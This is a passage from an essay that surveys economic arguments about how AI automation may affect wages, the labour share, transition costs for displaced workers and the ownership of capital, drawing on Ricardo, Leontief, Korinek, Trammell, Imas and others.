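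Someone can therefore lose a positional good without becoming poorer in dollars. If the porter's pay is flat while other families' incomes rise, they will outbid her. Cheaper shirts don't help her compete, since the other families save on shirts too.

Imas and Kristóf Madarász tested how much exclusion itself matters to buyers. In their experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't get it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't paying to impress anyone.

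Money spent on getting ahead of others does not necessarily go to workers. A company that wants a better legal team than its opponent may one day buy more AI lawyers. Trammell also expects some of the rich to compete through what they own, such as sports teams and rocket companies, or through the size of their fortunes.

### Services valued because a person provides them

Imas is more hopeful for workers. He thinks people will pay for certain services partly because a human provides them, and he calls these services the relational sector. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided it had gone too far and began hiring more baristas for each café. He also includes teachers, nurses, therapists and childcare workers.

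A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of its tasks. In the conversation with Patel, Imas described a doctor whose paperwork and phone calls are all automated. The doctor still has work if patients will pay more to have a person give them the diagnosis and support them afterwards.

He expects automation to increase the demand for such work. Cheap manufactured goods leave people with more to spend, and richer people spend a larger share of their money on services in which the human element matters. Baumol's cost disease then raises the price of those services further. In his account, these rising prices, once a problem for people paying for care or education, become a source of jobs.

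His experimental evidence comes from an auction of art prints he ran with Graelin Mandel. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person but only 21% to one made by AI. Bidders seemed to think anyone could reproduce AI art. The result supports the claim that human authorship can make an object more exclusive, but it is weaker evidence about nursing, because a kind nurse is worth no less to a patient when other patients have one too.

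Imas claims that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. He accepts that workers' share of income may shrink, and that land, energy and computing power may absorb much of what people spend. He also says that his argument works best for rich countries.

### Trammell's doubts and the replies

Trammell starts with the strongest case he can make for human labour. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods each person has and *L* the quantity of human services. A person's satisfaction is:

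**satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)**

The term e^−K shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. Machine-made goods can therefore provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human services only up to 1. This person could live very well without human services. But each additional machine-made good adds less than the one before, and in a competitive market its price falls accordingly. If *L* stays at 1, the formula gives these shares of spending:

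| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Even a mild taste for human services can thus send almost all spending to workers once machines have made everything else plentiful. But Trammell thinks this is unlikely in practice, mainly because the formula has only one kind of machine-made good, while people who have enough of one thing start wanting something new.

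New inventions can keep people spending on goods even after they have enough of the old ones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend nearly all their additional income on singers. A thousand years later, Mongolians still spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors kept giving them other things to want, including cars and smartphones. AI could invent new goods much faster.

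Human services also have to compete for people's time. Watching a play takes an evening that the audience could have spent on something else. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may not go to the play even when it is free. Human services would also have to compete for spending with other scarce things, from beaches to patented drugs.

Trammell draws on Joachim Hubmer's study of the American economy. Hubmer found that richer households do spend a larger share of their money on goods and services that take a lot of labour. Yet as the country became richer, workers' share of income fell, because new technology kept creating more uses for capital.

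Imas replies that education, care, hospitality and similar services are a better comparison than performers. These services employ nearly 50 million Americans, while wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6% of GDP. He also thinks the decline of craft work may be temporary. Most families bought machine-made shirts because they couldn't afford anything else, and families may return to human work when they are rich enough. Billionaires already spend heavily on handmade clothes and personal chefs.

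Trammell replied in the comments under Imas's essay that billionaires are a poor guide to future spending because they are choosing among the goods of 2026. A rich person in medieval England spent a lot on human services, but an American with the same purchasing power today has far more to choose from. He added that the model behind Imas's essay leaves out the arrival of new kinds of goods, which he considers decisive.

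The 50 million jobs do not settle the argument either. A hospital may employ nurses because patients want a person beside them, or because no machine can yet do the work. Only the first reason would protect nurses' jobs as machines improve. Researchers could distinguish between the two reasons by offering people the same service with and without a human at different prices, but Imas told Patel that economists do not have such data.

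Even if Trammell is right about workers' share of income, their pay could still rise. He takes no firm position on wages and thinks they could rise or fall to zero. Suppose the labour share fell from 60% to 5% while the economy grew thirtyfold. Workers' total income would be two and a half times what it was, and they could buy far more of anything that machines make. But owners' income would be about 71 times as high as before, and workers would be bidding against them for homes.

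## What counts as a cost of transition

A transition cost is a loss that someone suffers because the economy is switching to automated production, even if they are later compensated. It need not reduce the country's total output. If competition from machines lowers a driver's pay by $200 a week, his employer or its customers may gain the same $200, but he is still worse off. If he loses his job, the country also loses what he could have produced during the time he spends looking for another.

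### Who bears each cost

When people lose earnings while out of work, the public bears part of the loss. Suppose a driver earns $1,000 a week and pays $200 of it in tax. He loses his job and spends 30 weeks on an unemployment benefit of $400 a week. His weekly income after tax falls from $800 to $400, so he loses $12,000 over the 30 weeks. The government loses $200 a week in tax and pays out $400 a week in benefits, for a total of $18,000.

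Lower pay in the next job can cost him far more. If he earns $800 a week for the following ten years, he loses another $104,000 before tax. Much of this loss comes from his skills losing their value, since a supermarket won't pay him extra for being able to reverse a 40-tonne truck. Adding the lost value of the skill to the lost pay would count the same loss twice.

Skills can also lose value for people who keep their jobs, a loss that layoff counts don't include. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers whose tasks AI can do, such as translators and routine coders. In the model, they compete with AI for work, so their pay falls as AI becomes more productive, regardless of how many of them it replaces, while total output rises.

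Worse working conditions are a cost even when pay does not fall, and who bears that cost depends on how easily workers can leave. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, describes Henry Ford's move to a moving assembly line in 1913 and 1914. Output per worker tripled within eighteen months, but annual staff turnover reached 370%, and Ford more than doubled pay to $5 a day. Workers in a town with one large employer would have had less chance of forcing a raise.

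When a town loses its main employer, the losses spread to people who never worked there. Shops lose customers and houses lose value, which makes it harder for owners to move to where the jobs are. Children born after the employer closes may also bear part of the cost. *The Past and Future of Work* (Schneider and Vipond, 2023) notes that past technological shocks may have entrenched disadvantages in particular places and families.

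A firm that automates its junior work may stop hiring trainees without dismissing anyone, so young people can lose jobs they would otherwise have been offered. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior work also teaches people to do the harder, better-paid work that comes later. Someone who is never hired to check invoices may miss both a first salary and the experience needed to become a senior accountant. Employers may also lose out years later, when they can't find experienced staff.

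Each displaced worker costs the government money. The philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri argues in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that governments depend heavily on taxes on wages and spending, so fewer workers and lower pay reduce their revenue. At the same time, more people need public support. Other taxpayers may cover the gap, or people who use public services may lose some of them. If the government borrows, later taxpayers will pay.

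### How long a loss lasts

Some losses end within a person's working life, some end only for the next generation, and some never end. If the driver had found an equally good job, his loss would have ended after 30 weeks, though he would not have recovered the $12,000.

A hypothetical handloom weaver is 45 when power looms make cloth cheaper and his pay falls from 20 shillings a week to 10. He could leave the trade, but his thirty years of practice are of little use elsewhere, and few employers will train a man with perhaps fifteen working years left. If good jobs for people like him appear 25 years later, he will be 70 or dead. His loss lasts for the rest of his life, though a historian might call it temporary. Many real handloom weavers did stay at their looms as their pay fell.

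His daughter is ten and can still enter another trade. If she grows up to earn 25 shillings a week, she will earn more than her father ever did. That doesn't prove the loss has ended, because her wage should be compared with what she would have earned without the power loom. Her father's poverty may also have forced her to start work early and miss out on an education. If she has recovered from all this by adulthood, the loss lasted one generation.

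The loss of work was permanent for horses, since later generations found no new work on a similar scale. According to *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015), the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, but had fallen to about 3 million by 1960.

Productivity statistics gave no warning, because output per horse rose as fewer horses brought in the same harvest, as Leontief (1979) observed in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*

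### Are people like horses?

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had lost theirs in farming. He made the comparison in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The argument has four steps:

1. A worker can live from work only if the work is worth at least the worker's upkeep.
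2. Machines that do all of a worker's tasks cheaply enough push the value of the work below that level.
3. AI and robots will become such machines for people.
4. Most people will therefore be unable to live from their work, and neither will their descendants.

Economists often answer the second step with comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything should do the tasks where the disadvantage is smallest. *Learning more from horse employment history* tests this on a horse that can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with three acres to plough should give one of them to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than it costs to keep the horse for a day, the farmer does better without the horse.

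*Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who wrote that there was always a wage at which every English horse could have stayed in work. That wage was too low to pay for the horse's feed. In America the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but tractors did little to reduce the other costs of keeping a horse, such as stables, vets and the farmer's time. People could face a similar problem if automation makes food cheap but leaves rents high.

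The third step is a forecast, and past success at finding new work is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. Horses also kept finding work after machines replaced them in some jobs. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one within three years. But the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, partly because goods had to be carried to and from the stations. The internal combustion engine then replaced horses in nearly all their jobs at once.

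*What about the horses* argues that people are in a better position than horses were. New machines often make people more productive because people can operate them, as a farmer drives a tractor. It also argues that AI will be much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, which leaves people room to specialise. A commenter replies that raising and training a person takes about 20 years, while starting another copy of an AI takes minutes. A small human advantage may not last when AI can be copied that quickly. This objection is strong if computing power is cheap, but much weaker if it is scarce.

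Cost also separates two economic models of a world in which machines can do everything. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call labour economically redundant when the machines that replace it cost less than a person needs to survive. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages would stay positive and on average exceed today's. Employing an accountant, for example, frees valuable computing power for other work. Her wage can't exceed the value of that computing power, however large the economy becomes. Restrepo's result is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that every worker could live on the wage.

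Other critics accept that wages may collapse but deny that people would then share the fate of horses, because people can own machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee make this point but also cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. Ownership would protect a shareholder far better than the weaver, whose main asset may be a loom that has also lost its value.

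People can also vote, as Leontief noted in writing that "human beings are not horses". Alaskans voted two to one for a fund that saves part of the state's oil revenue, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884. Sterri doubts that votes would be enough. He argues that ordinary people won welfare states and political rights partly because they could stop production by striking and because countries needed them to fight. Workers replaced by AI would have lost much of that power when they needed it.

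Imas makes the remaining objection, that people will pay for some work because a person does it. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason to expect human labour to last. Restrepo asks whether parents would really refuse better medical care for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. People still want horses for racing and pony rides, but this work employs only a small fraction of the number of horses that once had jobs. Demand for work valued because a person does it would have to be very large to keep most people employed.

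The horse argument therefore shows that a permanent loss of work is possible, but not that it is likely. Its fourth step also leaves out income from property and public benefits, which people would depend on to live if wages collapsed.

### Why speed matters

Most displaced horses were not slaughtered at first. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, so the decline could come partly from animals dying of old age.

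An occupation can shrink in a similar way. Suppose 4,000 drivers are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 64, and 100 retire each year. If self-driving trucks remove 100 jobs a year, companies can stop hiring and never dismiss anyone. If the trucks remove all the jobs in ten years, 1,000 drivers retire in that time and 3,000 have to find other work in mid-career. For a steady decline that takes up to 40 years:

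**share who must move in mid-career = 1 − years the change takes ÷ 40**

Slow change still has a cost, because each year 100 young people who might have become drivers have to choose something else, but they choose before spending twenty years learning the job. When change is slow, people can also share out the remaining work by working shorter hours, as Keynes proposed. Leontief noted that the average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then stopped falling.

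Levy Yeyati models what happens when change comes too fast for this. Displaced workers queue for a limited number of retraining places, and some give up. Automation starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, with the worst year given by:

**peak share of workers displaced per year = share eventually displaced × speed ÷ 4**

If 20% of workers eventually lose their jobs and the speed is 0.2, automation takes about 22 years to go from 10% to 90% complete, and displacement peaks at 1% of workers a year. At a speed of 0.8, it takes five and a half years and displacement peaks at 4%. The same number of people lose their jobs in both cases, but the faster change leaves more of them waiting for new jobs at once, and more people leave the labour force for good.

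Pay statistics can hide the cost to workers who give up. In the model, people who retrain under fast adoption earn less at first because so many others are retraining too, but they earn more later because the people who gave up no longer compete with them. The model assumes that people who give up never return, so we can't use it to estimate how many would. In *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati adds that older workers are more likely to give up and less likely to finish retraining.

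Workers can also be slow to move into the jobs a new technology creates, and this delay does harm. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses census data on American men to compare two periods. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for workers such as machinists and toolmakers. Employment in these occupations grew quickly, and men aged 30 and over moved into them nearly as readily as younger men.

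After 1980, computers and communications technology raised the demand for workers such as managers and scientists. Relative pay in these occupations rose within a decade, but their share of employment didn't grow until after 2000. Almost all the growth came from men under 30. Slow adoption of the technology alone doesn't explain the delay in employment growth, because pay would then have risen slowly too.

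Adão and colleagues think the difference comes from how well skills transfer. The growing jobs of 1900 involved much the same mix of manual, routine and mental tasks as other jobs, while those of 1980 did not. The comparison is rough because they had no detailed data on tasks in 1900, so they used later descriptions of the same occupations.

In this model, each generation chooses its skills when it starts work. If older workers' skills don't transfer, pay jumps in the jobs that new technology favours, young people train for those jobs, and the economy adjusts as older workers retire. In the version that fits the computer era, generations already at work in 1980 could expect to miss half of the adjustment. Making skills much more transferable reduced the welfare loss from slow adjustment by about a third.

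The study follows people into growing occupations, so it doesn't measure what happened to workers displaced by machines. A man of 50 who didn't retrain in 1985 may have kept a good job. But the study suggests that AI would be hardest on older workers if it both arrived quickly and favoured skills they didn't have.

An earlier version, *Technological transitions with skill heterogeneity across generations*, warns that judging such a change by its first years is too pessimistic, because the change unfolds over many generations. However, a 45-year-old weaver may not live past those first years.

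### Fairness between generations

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, a person's happiness matters equally whenever that person lives. This gives a reason to think a society may let a weaver lose half his income so that his grandchildren can be rich, because large enough gains to later people can outweigh his loss.

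This view can still give extra weight to the poor. Suppose doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, and halving it does an equal amount of harm. The weaver's income falls from 20 shillings to 10, and each grandchild's rises from 40 to 50. Each change is 10 shillings, but it takes more than three grandchildren's gains to outweigh his loss. However, a useful machine may benefit millions of people for centuries, so on this view their total gains could justify almost anything that happened to him.

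John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this kind of sum could demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the benefit of much richer ones. He argued that people who didn't know which generation they belonged to would want each generation to leave something for the next, but would ask less of a poor generation than of a rich one. On this view, the size of the grandchildren's gain does not by itself justify impoverishing the weaver.

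Rawls was writing about how much a whole generation should save for later ones, but some of the people who gain from the power loom are the weaver's contemporaries, including mill owners and everyone who buys cheaper cloth. They could compensate him within his lifetime.

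## How automation divides income between workers and owners

In 1821 the English economist David Ricardo published a chapter arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and that workers who thought machines harmed them were often right. He had believed otherwise for most of his career, and in 1819 he had told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

### Ricardo's chapter on machinery

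In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo illustrates his earlier view with stockings. If machines let workers make four times as many stockings and customers want only twice as many, some stocking makers lose their jobs. But their employer still has his capital, so he hires just as many people to make something else. Wages stay the same, and everyone gets cheaper stockings.

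The *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy* dates Ricardo's change of mind about machinery to the winter of 1820–21, when he was writing notes on a book by his friend and rival Thomas Malthus. The notes led him to see that employers pay wages out of only one part of their capital. "On Machinery" appeared in the third edition of his own book in May 1821. His follower John McCulloch, who had recently adopted Ricardo's old view, complained bitterly. Ricardo replied that the new conclusions were as easy to prove as geometry.

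David Ricardo gave the example of a capitalist who owns £20,000. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and uses the other £13,000 to pay workers who produce food and other necessities. They produce £15,000 worth a year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000, a 10% profit on his £20,000. One year he has half of the workers build a machine instead.

| | Before | While building | Afterwards |
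|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid in the year | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of the machine | none | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the building year he has only £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for wages. His capital is still worth £20,000, but he can now pay fewer than half of his workers.

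In Ricardo's example, the capitalist makes the same £2,000 profit with or without the machine. Ricardo thought he still had reason to build it, because the first person to use a new machine would earn extra profit until others copied it. After that, goods would be cheaper, so £2,000 would buy more. The capitalist loses nothing when total output halves, so he has no reason to prevent it.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He thought owners would save more as goods became cheaper, and that these savings would soon employ more people than the machine had displaced. He also thought inventions usually came gradually, so they mostly affected how people invested new savings. He argued that a country that kept machines out would drive capital abroad, where it would employ none of that country's workers.

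The harm in his example arises because the capitalist has only £20,000 of capital. If he had borrowed another £7,500 to build the machine, he wouldn't have had to take the money from his wage fund. Economists no longer think of wages as coming from a stock of food, but how quickly new capital appears still matters a great deal.

### Dividing work into tasks

Economists who study automation now usually divide work into tasks. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a task-based model to explore how AI might affect the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it as a working paper.

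In the model, all production consists of tasks such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. When both a person and a machine can do a task, firms choose the cheaper one:

**cost of a task = min { w ÷ (A × α<sub>L</sub>), r ÷ α<sub>K</sub> }**

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *r* is the cost of renting a machine for an hour. The two α terms measure how much of the task a worker (L) and a machine (K) can do in an hour. *A* is general know-how, which makes workers more productive at every task, and "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in brackets.

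Suppose a call-centre worker earns $30 an hour and helps 10 customers an hour, at a cost of $3 each. Software that costs $8 an hour and helps only 4 customers an hour brings the cost down to $2 each, so the firm chooses the software even though it is less than half as fast. If rising demand for computing power pushed the software's price above $12 an hour, the firm would go back to the worker.

Automation affects the demand for labour in three ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect is the rise in demand elsewhere as production gets cheaper and incomes grow. The reinstatement effect is the further rise in demand when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

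An economy that spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks can illustrate all three. People do 60 of the tasks, so the labour share is 60%. Output per worker is $100,000, so average pay is $60,000. Machines then take over six of the 60 tasks. The table shows how average pay afterwards depends on how much output per worker rises and whether new tasks for people replace old ones that machines did.

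| | Output per worker rises by 5% | Output per worker rises by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No new tasks for people | $56,700 | $64,800 |
| Three new tasks for people | $59,850 | $68,400 |

Without new tasks, output per worker has to rise by 11% to keep pay at $60,000. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* also distinguishes the labour share, which automation always lowers, from the demand for labour, which it can raise or lower.

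The example oversimplifies by leaving out Baumol's cost disease. Korinek and colleagues assume that tasks complement each other, as an architect's drawings complement a bricklayer's work. With their numbers, a machine that cuts the cost of a task by three quarters halves that task's share of spending. This helps workers, who do the tasks that are still expensive.

### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it replaces workers but saves little money. Suppose a supermarket pays its cashiers $100 to serve a certain number of customers, and self-checkout machines can do it for $98. The cashiers lose $100 of income, and everyone else gains only $2. If the machines did it for $20, the cashiers would lose the same $100, but the supermarket and its customers would have $80 more to spend, some of it on other people's work.

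A very good machine can do less harm to workers as a group than a mediocre one. Both shift all the wages for a task to the owners of capital, but the mediocre machine barely raises productivity, so workers gain almost nothing to offset the loss.

The cashiers would lose in either case, but so-so automation might also lower average pay across the economy. Supermarkets that replace cashiers need a lot of machines. If manufacturers cannot easily produce more, the price of renting equipment rises for everyone, including builders and hospitals. These employers can then afford less equipment, which makes their workers less productive. When the saving from automation is small, this harm can outweigh it.

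### How quickly capital can expand

In a competitive economy, the whole productivity gain goes to workers and the owners of capital. With a labour share of 60%, Korinek and colleagues' equation for the division is approximately:

**0.6 × % rise in wages + 0.4 × % rise in the rental price of capital = % rise in productivity**

In the middle scenario, AI raises productivity by about 3% by 2030. If the rental price of capital stays the same, workers receive the entire gain and average pay rises by about 5.5%. If the rental price rises by 4.6%, average pay rises by only about 2%.

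How much the rental price rises depends on the elasticity of capital supply, which is the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1% rise in the rental price. If the elasticity is high, investors build many more data centres and machines when the return rises slightly, and competition between owners brings the return back down. If it is low, owners of existing machines can keep charging more.

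Korinek and colleagues tested how much this matters by running their scenarios with different elasticities. The table compares the 2030 results of their extreme scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, with the path the economy would have taken without AI.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Perfectly elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no-AI path | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
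| Capital stock, compared with no-AI path | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Net return on capital (6.5% without AI) | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

The AI is equally capable in all four columns, yet average pay ranges from well below the no-AI path to far above it. Average pay leaves out people without work. Workers' total income, which is GDP multiplied by the labour share, is 17% below the no-AI path in the first column and 17% above it in the last. In the middle scenario, average pay ranges from 1.6% below the no-AI path to 5.6% above it.

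Nobody has measured the right elasticity for AI. Korinek and colleagues use 3 as their main estimate. They halved a figure of about 6 from earlier research, partly because the earlier figure describes an adjustment that takes decades. Even 3 may be too high for the next few years, because the memory chip shortage may last for most of the period the model covers.

The model also gives the elasticity at which average pay would neither rise nor fall. With a labour share of 60%, it is roughly:

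**break-even elasticity = [ψ × ((1 − ρ) ÷ a − 0.5) − 0.1] ÷ 0.6**

In the middle scenario, 75% of AI use replaces workers instead of helping them (ψ = 0.75), one new task appears for every four automated (ρ = 0.25), and AI cuts the cost of a task by 36% (*a* = 0.45, the cost saving measured as a logarithm). Average pay then rises if the elasticity is above 1.3. If AI cut costs by only 10%, the elasticity would have to be above 8 or 9. So-so automation, which saves little, is therefore the worst case for wages because it needs a great deal of new capital to avoid lowering them.

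Korinek and colleagues describe one bad combination of assumptions in a footnote. AI is as capable as in their middle scenario, but 90% of its use replaces workers, no new tasks appear and the elasticity is 1. Under these assumptions, GDP ends up 7.2% above the no-AI path, while workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

### Could wages rise and then collapse?

In standard models, capital expands over several decades until its return falls back to normal, and workers receive the productivity gain. Ricardo expected something similar. But this result depends on the return eventually falling as capital grows, which may not happen once machines can do every task.

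Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task people can. As computers improve, machines take over harder and harder tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. An hour of labour remains worth more than a unit of capital as long as:

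**capital ÷ labour > share of tasks automated ÷ share of tasks not automated**

In one illustration, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. As machines take over the first 83% of tasks, wages rise to nearly seven times their starting level, because people are doing the few tasks that machines cannot. Wages then fall by about 85%, returning to their starting level once machines can do 91% of tasks, although output is by then eleven times as high.

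Wages fall because displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Eventually, so many workers are available for those tasks that an additional worker adds no more than an additional machine would. Investing in more capital delays this point, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment.

They simulated four versions of the race. In the first, there are always enough harder tasks left, and wages rise forever. In two others, machines learn to do everything, within 20 years in one and within five in the other, and wages collapse. Korinek notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that in the 20-year version, wages grow at first and collapse before machines can do every task. In the fourth, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up.

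A permanent collapse therefore depends on machines running out of harder tasks to learn. Korinek and Suh argue that this might happen, because the human brain has finite computing capacity. They also doubt that new kinds of work would help. A prompt engineer, for instance, reads, judges and decides, all of which people did before the job existed. If machines could already do all three, they could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

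That is a good reply to anyone who counts on the reinstatement effect, but it is less convincing for jobs that people want a human to do, such as judge or priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even after full automation became possible. Their main model also assumes that machines are equally good at every task they can do, which leaves workers no comparative advantage in automated tasks.

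### Capital as a substitute for labour

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect workers' share of income to fall to almost nothing after full automation. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital used to help workers by making their labor more valuable. For example, a workshop with more hammers than workers gains little from another hammer but a lot from another worker.

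The split of income between workers and owners depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between workers and machines when their relative cost changes. Suppose capital receives 40% of income, and then capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return on capital falls so far that capital's share drops to 25%. If the elasticity is 2, firms find uses for the additional machines, and capital's share rises to about 49%. When the elasticity is above 1, owners who keep investing take a growing share of income.

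Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States. This evidence counts against Piketty, but it can't settle what will happen next, because all of the studies describe economies in which machines needed people. Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on whether robots will be able to build, run and repair other robots, and they do not say when that might happen.

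In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income a good deal but doubts that it will reach 100%. He thinks it could if machines became perfect substitutes for people at everything, or if capital kept growing faster than labour without limit, but he considers both cases extreme.

For capital to grow without limit, its return has to stay high enough to keep people investing. Albrecht suggests that savers want about 3% a year for waiting. They also have to cover the value their machines lose as they wear out and become obsolete, which he thinks could be 30% a year for AI hardware. Each new machine would then have to earn more than 33% a year, no matter how many already existed. If the return fell below that, investment would only replace old machines, and capital's share of income might level off at 70% or 80%.

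Albrecht is right that easy substitution between capital and labour does not by itself drive the labour share to zero, and neither does perfect substitution. In Korinek and Suh's model of a fully automated economy, an hour of labour still earns as much as a unit of capital, so the labour share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing.

His point about obsolescence is weaker. A chip loses value quickly because the next one is better or cheaper, which also means the same savings will buy more computing power next year. The 33% hurdle includes the loss on the old chip but not the benefit of the new one.

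A limit on capital would not necessarily protect workers either. Albrecht suggests that shortages of land or minerals could stop capital from growing. But when Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of minerals to their model, growth eventually stopped and wages still collapsed, because mineral owners, rather than workers, held the scarce resource. Workers would benefit from a bottleneck only if it were human labour.

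### Can a lower labour share raise wages?

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) reach a much more hopeful conclusion about the present. Automation raises average pay if it increases output per worker proportionally more than it reduces the labour share. They prove that, under certain conditions, the labour share that maximises average pay depends only on capital per worker.

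They then estimated that the labour share was above that point in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, so further automation would raise average pay. Using US data from 1954 to 2019, they estimated that reducing the labour share by 1% (from 60% to 59.4%, say) would raise pay by about 2.4%. They attributed 16% of the growth in American real wages over those years to the falling labour share.

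One condition is that firms compete. If the labour share falls because a few large employers can hold down pay or charge high prices, output may not rise and workers lose, as Autor and Kausik acknowledge. Economists disagree about how much of the fall in the American labour share came from technology and how much from market power, and the 16% figure depends on the answer.

The estimates also depend on the unit used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik infer how much output rises when machines take over a task, rather than observing it directly, and their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked. For a country with a labour share of 60% and $200 of capital per hour worked, the simplest version of the formula implies that a 1% fall in the labour share raises pay by about 2.2%. If we write the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars, the formula gives a fall in pay of about 2%.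 The real effect cannot depend on the unit, so the estimates are much less reliable than the theorem.

The theorem is compatible with Korinek and Suh's model. In both, automation can raise pay up to a point and lower it afterwards. Autor and Kausik may be right that rich countries have not yet reached that point, but their data end before the current generation of AI and can't show how quickly AI might take a country past it.

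### Who owns the capital?

In *Transformative AI* (2026), a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek warned that if AI devalues labour, most of the benefits will go to the owners of capital. A worker who owned enough capital would be protected from the loss of wages, but replacing a $60,000 wage takes about $920,000 at a return of 6.5% a year, and still about $720,000 at the 8.3% return in the extreme scenario.

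Few workers have anything close to that. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% held no shares in 2022. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies.

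The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel don't expect ordinary houses to gain much value from automation, because houses can't be used to make robots or computers. Much of a city home's value comes from being near other people, which may matter less if fewer people need to live near a job. Unlike the owner of the flat beside the park, someone with a modest house in an ordinary area could lose both their wage and some of their home's value.

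Shares should do better, but small investors cannot easily buy into every company. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. Their shares belong mostly to founders, early employees and large investors, so a worker with a pension fund may miss much of a new company's growth before it goes public.

Trammell and Patel think differences in saving rates and investment returns would add up over time. Large university endowments earned higher returns than small ones between 1980 and 2010, partly because they could hire better managers. If nearly all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income would be around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving more and earning higher returns, the gap would keep growing unless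 governments redistributed some of the income.

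## Wages and living standards in the British Industrial Revolution

If capital grows too slowly, workers may miss out on the gains from new technology for decades. Something like this may have happened in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, roughly between 1760 and 1850. In an 1845 book describing the factory towns, Friedrich Engels accused industrialists of growing rich "on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Economic historians still disagree about how far he was right.

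### Allen's evidence

In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared growth in output per worker with growth in the average real wage before and after 1840.

| | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

He named the earlier period Engels' pause. It was at its worst between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and real wages didn't grow.

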